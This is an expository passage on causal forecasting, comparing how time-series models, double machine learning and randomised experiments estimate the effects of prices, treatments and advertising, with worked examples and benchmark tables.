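DoTime, a benchmark by Thumm and colleagues, contains more than 10,000 simulated series spread over eight causal graphs, including graphs with a backdoor path, an instrument or a hidden confounder. When Bai ran the forecasting models Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 on it, they had the lowest forecast errors of all the methods tested but were worse than a simple regression at predicting whether an intervention would raise or lower the target.

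| Method | Squared error relative to the target's variance | Correct direction, all graphs | Correct direction, backdoor graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.44 | 68% | 68% |
| TiRex-2 | 0.49 | 67% | 67% |
| Regression without adjustment | 0.57 | 77% | 79% |
| Regression with backdoor adjustment | 0.63 | 60% | 81% |

Adjustment helped slightly on the graph it was designed for, but it scored well below the simple regression over all eight graphs. This is partly because DoTime's version predicts the target's average where the method does not apply.

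In a more controlled comparison, Thumm and colleagues trained two networks of the same size, one on simulated interventions and the other on observations only. Both had a root mean squared error of 0.67, but the first got the direction right 66% of the time and the second 57%. This advantage disappeared on two other sets of series whose dynamics were absent from the training data. The direction scores are not comparable with Bai's because the scoring differs. Predicting the target's average scores 67% here and 53% in Bai's test.

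Forecast accuracy can be a better guide to how well a model predicts a driver's effect when nothing confounds the driver. *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models* (Won, 2026) tested three of the same pretrained models on simulated machines, such as an oscillator pushed by a random force. Across models and machines, forecast error and the error in the predicted effect had a rank correlation of 0.92, as theory predicts for a randomised driver that causes most of the target's movement.

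The models still underestimated the effects. Chronos-2 predicted changes that were 0.33 to 0.80 times their true size. On the oscillator, its error levelled off at 0.57 of the true effect, even with 8,192 past observations. A classical regression on past values of the force and the position reduced the error to 0.02 with 256 observations. Through their standard interfaces, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS relate the target only to the driver's value at the same moment, so they predicted almost no effect in systems that respond with a delay. Adding 32 lagged copies of the driver raised TimesFM-2.5's predicted effects to roughly the right size, but their timing was still poor.

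Won also tried withholding some of the target's past from Chronos-2. Hiding a random quarter of it reduced the typical error in the predicted effect from 0.65 to 0.57, but hiding three quarters raised it to 0.79. Adding random noise to the past values lowered the error most, to 0.48. The experiments do not show why, but they suggest that Chronos-2 relies too heavily on the target's exact recent path and that removing most of that path does not fix the problem.

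Heating and cooling systems pose the same problem as the reacting price, because a thermostat responds to the temperature it controls. In *ThermoForce*, Wang (2026) simulated buildings twice with different thermostat settings. In Chicago, a simple physical model fitted to ordinary records had the lowest forecast error, 0.76 degrees, but its error for the effect of a new setting was 1.36 degrees. Wang's own model, which estimates the effect of heating separately, had a forecast error of 0.82 degrees and an effect error of 0.75 degrees. In Phoenix, the simple model got the direction of the effect wrong almost every time, but it also forecast badly there, so a backtest would have given some warning.

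### Driver values that are missing from the history

Even without confounding, a what-if forecast may involve a price the shop has never charged. Ashok, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *WhatIf-Bench*, tested such forecasts with simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. They set the drivers themselves and specified how the target responds. Their test includes newer models, such as TimesFM-3, and general-purpose language models. The skill score is the percentage reduction in error compared with repeating the last value.

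| Method | Driver values seen before | New driver values |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 43% |
| TS-ICL, a pretrained forecasting model | 80% | 24% |
| XGBoost, a decision-tree method | 65% | 7% |
| Linear regression | 49% | −7% |

Pan, Selvam and colleagues (2026), in *CovNovBench*, found a similar pattern with simulated tumours, river flows and intensive care records. Six pretrained models had higher errors with new treatment values in 52 of 54 comparisons. Some of that increase may come from larger movements in the target, which are harder for any method to forecast. In WhatIf-Bench, Claude Opus 4.8's score on new values rose from 24% with the shortest record of past changes in the drivers to 58% with the longest. A shop that has varied its prices widely is therefore better placed to forecast the effect of a new price than one that has always charged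 5 or 6.

### The designer's choices

The effects in all these simulations are known because someone chose the graph and wrote the equations. Bai's equations have no arrow from Y(t−1) to X(t), which means the manager never cuts the price after a slow day, so the tests do not cover the case in which past sales are a confounder. Thumm and colleagues acknowledge that DoTime has no confounders with a trend or a season, yet the most obvious confounders of sales and deaths are seasonal: holidays, heat and influenza.

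A single counterexample from a simulation can disprove a general claim. If a model finds an effect of 0.47 where there is none, the differences between its forecasts can't always be read as causal effects. But a simulation can't show how often real shops are in that situation or how strong their confounding is. *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data* (2019) points out that synthetic data tend to match the researcher's assumptions and almost by definition contain no "unknown unknowns".

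Rankings of methods are fragile for the same reason. *CausalProfiler* (2025) cites evidence that minor changes to the simulated process can change the rankings, and *Position* (2025) warns that designers' freedom to choose the settings can bias comparisons between studies. Algorithms can also exploit artefacts of the simulation. In many simulated systems, variance increases from cause to effect, so a causal discovery method can guess the order of the variables from their variances alone. Ferdous and Gani (2026), in *Composable Causality*, measure this pattern and remove it by standardising the variables. They also use the true graph to tune the methods they compare, and call the results optimistic because nobody has that graph in practice.

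### The wind tunnel and the light tunnel

Laboratory systems remove one of these objections, because physical processes generate the data instead of equations chosen by researchers. *The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) describes two computer-controlled boxes built for testing algorithms. The wind tunnel has two fans, a hatch and several barometers. The light tunnel has a coloured light source, two rotating polarisers and light sensors. The researchers know most of the causal graph from physics and checked it with randomised experiments. Some influences remain unmeasured, such as the weather, which affects all the barometer readings at once.

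Methods that infer graphs can perform poorly even on these systems, which are simpler than a shop. PCMCI+, a discovery algorithm for time series, found few of the true arrows in the wind tunnel and did about as well as random guessing, although the data were of the kind it is meant for. Gamella and colleagues also tested the idea behind invariant prediction. They predicted a light sensor's reading either from its direct causes, which are the settings of the light source, or from those settings plus other variables. The regressions with added variables were more accurate under the original conditions, but became less accurate than the regression on causes alone when an experiment changed the added variables directly or indirectly. The regression on causes alone was the most stable overall. Nastl and Hardt did not find such a reversal in their data on people, perhaps because the shifts were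 milder and many causes were missing.

Bai used recordings in which the chambers' controls followed random walks. The controls were set experimentally, so a regression on a whole recording identifies their effects. But within a stretch of 576 measurements, two random walks often rise and fall together by chance, which creates the same problem for a forecaster as confounding. In the wind tunnel, the driver was the power of the intake fan, the confounder was the power of the exhaust fan, and the target was the air pressure inside the tunnel relative to outside. The intake fan's effect on the pressure was 16.4. The table shows the typical (root mean squared) error in estimates of this effect.

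| Method | Exhaust fan hidden | Its past supplied | Its future also supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 21.2 | 34.8 | 7.9 |
| Chronos-2 | 13.1 | 11.3 | 10.5 |
| TiRex-2 | 15.9 | 15.2 | 14.1 |

The models understated effects here, whereas in the simulations they overstated them after confounded history. Chronos-2's average estimate was 0.33 to 0.47 of the true effect and TiRex-2's was about 0.2. The estimates hardly varied with the chance correlation between the fans, which Bai describes as insensitivity to the driver rather than adjustment for the confounder. TiRex-2 did little better than a method that always estimated zero effect, which would have an error of 16.4.

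Cautious estimates still helped when the exhaust fan's future values were missing, because least squares then fitted the chance correlations and made larger errors than either model. The benchmark may also account for part of the shortfall, since even with the exhaust fan's future values, least squares estimates averaged only 0.77 of the effect identified from the whole recording. Chronos-2 reached 0.65 to 0.77 of the true effect when the fans' roles were swapped, and 0.56 to 0.84 in the light tunnel.

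### Retraining on randomised series

If a model's associations come from its training data, training it on different data should change its forecasts. Bai retrained Chronos-2 for a few minutes on 3,000 simulated series with randomised drivers. This reduced the confounding gap by 78% when the model had the confounder's past values and by 82% when it also had its future values. Giving the original model some randomised series alongside the series it had to forecast had much less effect.

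In a first attempt, every simulated series had a positive effect, and the model estimated an effect of 0.24 where there was none, even after a randomised history. Adding series with zero and negative effects removed this error.

Retraining also damaged ordinary forecasting. On 200 hourly series from the M4 competition, the error rose by an average of 47%, but by only 10% for the median series. Bai traced most of the average loss to forgetting. Mixing in synthetic series like those used in the model's original training, and adjusting only a small set of added weights, kept the increase to about 1% on average and 3% for the median series. The gap then fell by 52% with the confounder's past and 61% with its future. This narrowly met the target Bai had set before the tests, which was to reduce the gap by at least half while losing at most 5% of accuracy. Bai tried nineteen versions, so the chosen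 one may have done well partly by luck, but repeating the training with three random seeds gave similar results.

The lighter retraining mostly makes the model match least squares, including its bias. When the true effect is zero and the confounder's future is unknown, the model still estimates an effect of 0.41, compared with 0.47 before retraining and 0.42 for least squares. Full retraining lowers the estimate to 0.25. Neither retrained version fully uses the data when the effect is identifiable. In the test with matched systems, the share of the difference that Chronos-2 recovered fell from 75% to 61% with the lighter retraining and to 48% with the full one.

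Won retrained Chronos-2 on simulated machines, which raised its predicted effects to between 0.83 and 0.96 of their true size, but its ordinary forecasts got worse for 82% of the M4 series tested. On an electronic circuit called Silverbox, the error rose from 0.54 to 0.63, while the classical regression had an error of 0.08. The circuit oscillates about once every nine measurements, faster than any oscillator in the training data. A second round of training with a wider range of speeds reduced the error to 0.44, so the original range explains only part of the failure.

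The retrained models did not transfer reliably to the tunnels either. After full retraining, Chronos-2's error in the wind tunnel fell from 10.5 to 8.3 when it was given the exhaust fan's future values, but rose from 13.1 to 17.9 when that fan was hidden, because the model now responded to chance correlations it had previously ignored. In the light tunnel, its estimates had been too small before retraining and were 1.6 to 2.1 times the true effect afterward.

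## Experiments and natural experiments: forecasts tested against changed prices and treatments

Companies sometimes change their prices abruptly, and a few set them at random. Researchers can use both kinds of change to check what a model predicts for a new price. Two such checks, one with train tickets and one with clothes, involve double machine learning, a method meant to stop a flexible forecasting model from distorting the estimated effect of a driver such as price.

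### How a flexible model loses the price effect

Machine learning models rely on regularisation, such as penalties on large coefficients, to avoid fitting noise. This usually improves forecasts from limited data, but it can also shrink the estimated effect of price or reverse its sign, even if the data include every confounder.

Suppose a railway charges more for trains it expects to fill. Let Z be the demand it can predict from the destination and date, X the price and Y the seats sold, all as deviations from their averages:

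X = Z + V
Y = −X + 3Z + noise

Z and the noise each have variance 1. V, the part of the price unrelated to expected demand, has a variance of only 0.1. Raising the price by one unit reduces sales by one seat, but busy trains have higher prices, so prices and sales rise together.

With unlimited data, an ordinary regression on X and Z gives the right coefficients, −1 and 3. Ridge regression instead minimises the mean squared error plus a penalty λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. Because X and Z nearly always move together, the model can forecast almost as well with two smaller coefficients that also add up to about 2. The price coefficient is −0.02 with λ = 0.05 and +0.28 with λ = 0.1, while the error variance rises from 1.00 to only 1.10 and 1.19. With a short history, the railway might accept that increase because the penalty also makes the model fit less noise.

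### Double machine learning

*Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016) introduced the method, which separates estimating the effect from the two prediction problems that the estimate depends on. Its simplest form has four steps.

1. Train a model to predict the outcome from all the features except the driver.
2. Train a second model to predict the driver from the same features.
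3. Calculate both models' errors on data that neither model saw in training.
4. Regress the outcome errors on the driver errors. The coefficient is the estimated effect.

In the railway example, the perfect prediction of sales in step 1 is 2Z, which leaves an error of −V plus noise. The perfect prediction of the price is Z, which leaves an error of V. Regressing the sales error on the price error gives a coefficient of −1. If the first two steps use ridge regression, the result changes much less than before.

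| Penalty λ | Price effect from one ridge regression | Price effect from double machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.05 | −0.02 | −0.93 |
| 0.1 | +0.28 | −0.77 |

The penalty does little harm because the mistakes it causes in the first two steps are multiplied together. With λ = 0.1, the sales model leaves 0.182Z in its errors and the price model leaves 0.091Z. Together they add 0.182 × 0.091 = 0.017 to the covariance in step 4, which is small next to the −0.1 from V. More generally, if each mistake shrinks faster than N^(−1/4) as the number of observations N grows, their product shrinks faster than N^(−1/2), the usual rate for sampling error.

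Step 3 guards against bias from overfitting. A model that has partly memorised its training data makes unusually small errors on that data, which can bias the estimated effect. *DoubleML* (2021), which describes a Python package for the method, recommends training the first two models on one half of the data and estimating the effect on the other. In cross-fitting, the halves then swap roles so that all the data contribute to the estimate.

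These steps do not correct for an unobserved confounder. Step 4 assumes that the part of the price the features cannot predict is unrelated to other influences on sales. If a manager sets discounts using a private list of events, those events still affect the errors in predicting both price and sales. In a linear model with unlimited data and no penalty, double machine learning gives the same coefficient as an ordinary regression, so at the market-square shop it would estimate an effect of 1.5 instead of 1. The method also needs some price variation that the features cannot predict. If they determined the price completely, step 4 would have no variation left from which to estimate the effect.

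### Train tickets and reversed price effects

In *Training and Evaluating Causal Forecasting Models for Time-Series*, Crasson, Nabet and Lécuyer (2024) applied the method to passenger trains. They trained on about 300,000 departures, each with a daily series of prices and seats sold, and kept about 100,000 more for testing. A train has about thirty possible prices, and operators choose higher ones when they expect strong demand.

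Two standard models, LightGBM and the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), forecast sales well. LightGBM is a decision-tree method that was already in commercial use on these data, and the TFT is a neural network. Crasson and colleagues then changed each train's price from the actual one to the next possible one. LightGBM estimated a positive effect of price on sales for 13% of the test trains, and the TFT did so for 28%. When they raised all prices for one train by 30%, both models forecast more passengers.

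The causal versions predict sales from the features alone, predict the price from the same features and estimate an effect θ that can differ between trains and days. They then put the parts together:

forecast = predicted sales + (planned price − predicted price) × θ

If the models forecast sales of 50 seats at a price of 40, and each one-unit price increase reduces sales by one seat, the forecast at a price of 45 is 45 seats.

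None of the models receives sales data from after a cut-off date in the booking period. The causal versions also exclude the prices charged between the cut-off and the day before the forecast. Crasson and colleagues give two reasons for this. First, a run of high prices is a sign of a busy train, and the researchers blame such signals for the reversed effects. Second, the patterns in recent prices and sales would change once the company used the model to set prices, so a model trained on the old patterns would receive unfamiliar inputs.

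The second reason is convincing for a plan that covers several weeks, because the later sales do not exist yet. Whether the first holds depends on how operators set prices. If they raise the price because a train has sold unexpectedly well since the cut-off, leaving out those sales biases the estimated effect, as in the earlier model with a reacting price. Crasson and colleagues have to assume that, given the features and the history up to the cut-off, the price is independent of what demand would have been at each price. They also treat the effect of earlier prices on today's sales as minor.

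### Abrupt price changes as a test

To score the estimated effects, Crasson and colleagues adapted regression discontinuity, a design from economics. They looked for days when a train's price changed, where the price had been constant for at least three days before the change and stayed constant for at least three days after it. They fitted one line to sales before the change and another to sales after it, and took the gap between the lines on the day of the change as the effect.

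For example, suppose a train sells 10, 11 and 12 seats on the three days before a price rise and 11, 12 and 13 on the three days after it. Average sales rose by one, but a line through the first three points reaches 13 on the day of the change, and a line through the last three, extended backwards, reaches 10, so the estimated effect is −3. The design assumes that sales would have continued smoothly if the price had stayed the same. Because demand varies by weekday, Crasson and colleagues first removed weekday patterns using comparable trains.

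The table shows some of the results. The "linear" versions assume that, for a given train and day, each unit of price has the same effect, while the "cumulative" version estimates a separate effect for each step between possible prices. The iTransformer is another neural network. Seats and prices are on an anonymised scale.

| Model | Forecast error (root mean squared) | Effect error (root mean squared) | Effect error (mean absolute) |
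|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.687 | 0.216 | 0.139 |
| TFT | 0.704 | 0.191 | 0.126 |
| Causal TFT, cumulative | 0.719 | 0.182 | 0.124 |
| Causal TFT, linear | 0.722 | 0.122 | 0.127 |
| Causal iTransformer, linear | 0.750 | 0.120 | 0.126 |

The standard models forecast best, as expected while operators keep making decisions the same way. The paper's main result is that the causal iTransformer has a 9% higher forecast error than LightGBM but a 37% lower effect error than the standard TFT.

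However, the figures behind the 37% cannot all be right. A root mean squared error is never smaller than the mean absolute error of the same predictions, but in both linear rows it is smaller. Either the table contains a mistake or the two columns come from different cases. By mean absolute error, the best causal version beats the TFT by only 1.5%. The cumulative version, whose figures are consistent, beats it by 5% in root mean squared error. The predicted effects are better evidence for the causal models. The causal TFT gave the expected sign for the train in the 30% example, and across the test set it predicted fewer and smaller positive effects than the standard models.

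The discontinuity test can be wrong if something else changes on the same day as the price. Suppose a band announces a concert on Tuesday, bookings jump, and the operator raises the price that evening. The price rise would then appear to have attracted passengers. A causal model trained without the latest bookings would err in the same direction, so the model and the test could agree and both be wrong. Economists have checks for discontinuities in time, but Crasson and colleagues had too few days around each price change to use them.

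They repeated the comparison with intensive care records, forecasting blood pressure for the next five hours and estimating the effects of mechanical ventilation and of drugs that raise blood pressure. For the first hour, the causal TFT's effect error was 2.86, against 2.91 for the standard TFT and 2.89 for an existing causal network. These gains of about 1 to 2% are smaller than the variation of around 0.1 between training runs. From the third hour on, the existing network was slightly better. The assumption behind the test is also less plausible in a hospital than on a railway, since a doctor may start a drug because the patient's blood pressure has just dropped.

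### A simulated fashion shop

Schultz, Stephan and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Forecasting for Pricing*, developed a similar method at the online fashion retailer Zalando. One network forecasts demand without knowing the planned discount, a second forecasts the discount, and a third estimates the price elasticity, which is the percentage change in demand for a 1% change in price. The final forecast is

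demand forecast × (planned price / predicted price)^elasticity.

If the first network predicts 100 sales at a 10% discount and the elasticity is −2, the forecast for a 40% discount at Zalando is 100 × (0.6/0.9)^(−2) = 225. The third network can only produce negative elasticities, so forecast sales cannot rise when the price rises. In the standard network used for comparison, demand can also change in only one direction with price.

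Schultz and colleagues first simulated about 4,500 articles over 100 weeks. A simple rule raised the discount when recent sales suggested stock would be left over at the end of the season, and lowered it when stock was running out. Discounts were therefore largest when seasonal demand was low. The models forecast five weeks ahead, both for discounts set by this rule and for other discounts between 0 and 50%. The table gives mean absolute errors.

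| Model | Usual pricing rule | Other discounts | Effect of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 11.5 | 16.3 | 45.8 |
| Double machine learning | 10.0 | 12.4 | 25.0 |
| The same without predicting the discount | 11.0 | 20.5 | 89.1 |

The last row shows that leaving out step 2 raised the ordinary forecast error by only a tenth but more than tripled the error in the price effect. A backtest under the usual pricing rule would have shown little sign of this larger error. Cross-fitting made no clear difference. The simulation favours the method in that it had no unobserved confounder. The pricing rule used only stock, past sales and chance, and the networks received both stock and past sales.

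### Cyber Week

For a test with real customers, Schultz and colleagues used Cyber Week, the sales event in late November when many articles have much larger discounts than usual. They trained each model twice, first on the normal data, which included earlier Cyber Weeks, and then on data in which they had replaced those weeks and the weeks on either side with other weeks from the same article's history. The second version of each model therefore had to forecast Cyber Week and the week after it with few such discounts in its training data.

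The table shows the demand error, a percentage measure that weights expensive articles more heavily. A forecast of zero for every article would have an error of 100%.

| Year | Causal, Cyber Weeks removed | Standard, Cyber Weeks removed | Causal, normal training | Standard, normal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 61.5 | 80.0 | 60.0 | 54.7 |
| 2020 | 65.9 | 88.1 | 62.5 | 57.4 |
| 2019 | 63.6 | 63.2 | 61.9 | 57.3 |

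With normal training, the standard network was better by about 5 points every year. When earlier Cyber Weeks were left out of the training data, the causal version was better by 22 points in 2020 and 19 in 2022, but had no advantage in 2019. A retailer with data from several years of similar sales events would therefore do better with the standard network, at least when forecasting the same event next year.

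Another test by Schultz and colleagues suggests that double machine learning explains only a small part of the causal version's lead in 2022. When they left out the prediction of the discount, the causal version's error rose from 61.5 to 64.7, still far below the standard network's 80.0. Even the demand forecast from the first step, which ignores the planned discounts, beat the standard network with an error of 68.1, so much of the gap reflects how badly that network handled unfamiliar discounts. The causal version also led by 4 to 7 points in the same comparison for ordinary weeks in April, June and October 2022.

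The ranking also depends on the measure. SARIMAX, a classical seasonal model, had a lower mean squared error than both networks in 2019 and 2020 when the earlier Cyber Weeks were missing, although Schultz and colleagues write that both networks consistently outperformed it.

Cyber Week is also a poor test of the price effect, because it brings advertising and extra customers along with the discounts. In the invented records of the ice cream shop, the shop sells 100 tubs on an ordinary day at full price, and a discount adds 20. A model fitted only to ordinary days would forecast 120 tubs for a holiday with a discount, when actual sales are 200. A model that overestimated the discount's effect at 80 tubs would forecast 180 and come much closer. Schultz and colleagues say they do not assume that their features include all confounders, because they want better forecasts rather than unbiased effects.

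### Advertising experiments at eBay and Facebook

Randomisation removes this ambiguity. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports large field experiments at eBay that measured what the company gained from paying for links in search results. The returns were a fraction of those estimated from historical data. For searches that included eBay's own name, the advertisements had no measurable short-term benefit.

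The historical estimates were too high because people who intend to buy something on eBay are more likely to search for it and click on a link. The graph is click ← intention → purchase. Clicks are a good feature for forecasting purchases, but most of these customers would have reached the site without the advertisement.

An experiment is direct evidence only about the company that ran it. In *A Large-Scale Field Experiment to Evaluate the Effectiveness of Paid Search Advertising*, Goette, Coviello and Gneezy describe a similar experiment with the car website Edmunds.com, which they consider arguably more representative than eBay. Their results were starkly different from eBay's.

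Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, tested double machine learning against 663 randomised advertising experiments run on Facebook from November 2019 to March 2020. In each, Facebook randomly chose who could see the campaign, but its auction system determined which of those people saw it. The researchers ignored the randomised control group and compared people who saw the advertisement with people who could have seen it but did not. They adjusted for more than 5,000 features, including each person's behaviour over the previous month and Facebook's own estimate of how likely the person was to respond.

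The table shows the median lift, where lift is the percentage by which the advertisement increased an outcome. Matching compares people with similar estimated probabilities of seeing the advertisement.

| Outcome | Randomised experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
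| Late steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning was better than matching, but its median estimate of the lift in purchases was still almost five times the median measured in the experiments. Gordon and colleagues call this more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". Facebook chooses an advertisement using information that exists at the moment of each auction, and it usually doesn't keep that information. The missing information is like the manager's private list of events, and even 5,000 other features did not make up for it.

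These results show that confounding can remain even when a model uses a long list of features, including past behaviour. They come from comparisons between people over a single campaign, so they don't measure how large the bias would be in a series of daily sales.

### Random prices in a supermarket chain

The experiment closest to the ice cream shop's problem took place at a grocery chain in the American Midwest. *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Cannot Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities* (Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos, 2024) describes 35 weeks in which 82 stores charged 389,890 random prices for 409 products, such as cheese, pasta and sweets. Each new price was the old one multiplied by a random number, mostly between 0.8 and 1.2. Another 34 stores set prices as usual.

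| Average price elasticity | Before the experiment | During the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Stores with usual prices throughout | −1.63 | −1.97 |
| Stores that switched to random prices | −2.05 | −0.34 |

A 10% price cut raises sales by about 20% according to the usual estimates, but by only 3 or 4% according to the experimental estimate. Bray and colleagues tried many corrections, including instruments such as the wholesale price. Controlling for promotions narrowed the gap, but no correction closed it. One correction compared only the week before each price change with the week after it. Its failure is a reason to be careful with the similar discontinuity test that Crasson and colleagues used for trains. The two settings differ, though, because nearly all of the grocery chain's usual price changes were temporary promotions.

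Lars Roemheld questions the experimental figure in one of two reviews of a 2026 revision of the paper, published in The Unjournal's *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Does Not Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities*. He calculates that with an elasticity of −0.34, the chain could raise prices by 20%, lose only about 7% of its volume and increase revenue by about 12%. Its gross margins would then rise to 30–35%, when 20–25% is typical. He finds it implausible that a grocer would forgo so much profit, and suggests that staff may not have put up all the experimental prices or that customers may not have noticed them.

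The other reviewer, who is anonymous, doubts that the whole gap is bias, because elasticity can differ between high and low prices and the random prices covered a different range from the usual ones. Bray and colleagues had partly addressed this in 2024 by estimating separate elasticities for low and high prices and for small and large changes, and the gap remained.

The two estimates may be useful for different decisions. The estimate of −0.34 describes what happens if the store changes the price without announcing it. A promotion usually also includes a shelf label or a page in a leaflet, so this estimate would be a poor basis for ordering stock before an advertised promotion. It also does not settle Roemheld's question about a general price rise, since customers may tolerate higher prices for pasta one week but change supermarket if everything becomes more expensive.

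### Using an experiment to score a forecast

Bray and colleagues use random prices to score estimates of elasticity, and forecasters could score their models in the same way. Suppose a product usually sells 100 units a week and the store raises its price by 20% at random. A model with an elasticity of −2 would forecast 69 units, while one with −0.34 would forecast 94. A backtest on the chain's usual prices could easily favour the first model, because the chain's promotions come with advertising. A few hundred random price changes would show which forecast is closer when only the price changes.

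The ice cream shop could run a small version of this test by tossing a coin each morning to choose between a price of 5 and a price of 6. In the invented records, sales differ greatly between holidays and ordinary days. If other daily variation has a standard deviation of 10, then after 100 days the plain difference in average sales between the two prices has a standard error of 6.7 tubs. If the shop first subtracts from each day's sales a forecast that accounts for holidays but not for that day's price, the standard error falls to 2.0. The effect of 20 tubs is then easy to distinguish from the 80 estimated from the historical averages.

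This is double machine learning, but the second step needs no estimation because each price is known to have a probability of one half. A poor sales forecast makes the estimate less precise but cannot bias it, so past sales belong in the forecast if they improve it. To learn what a permanent discount would do, the shop would have to randomise prices over longer periods, so that customers have time to use up the food they stored in their freezers.
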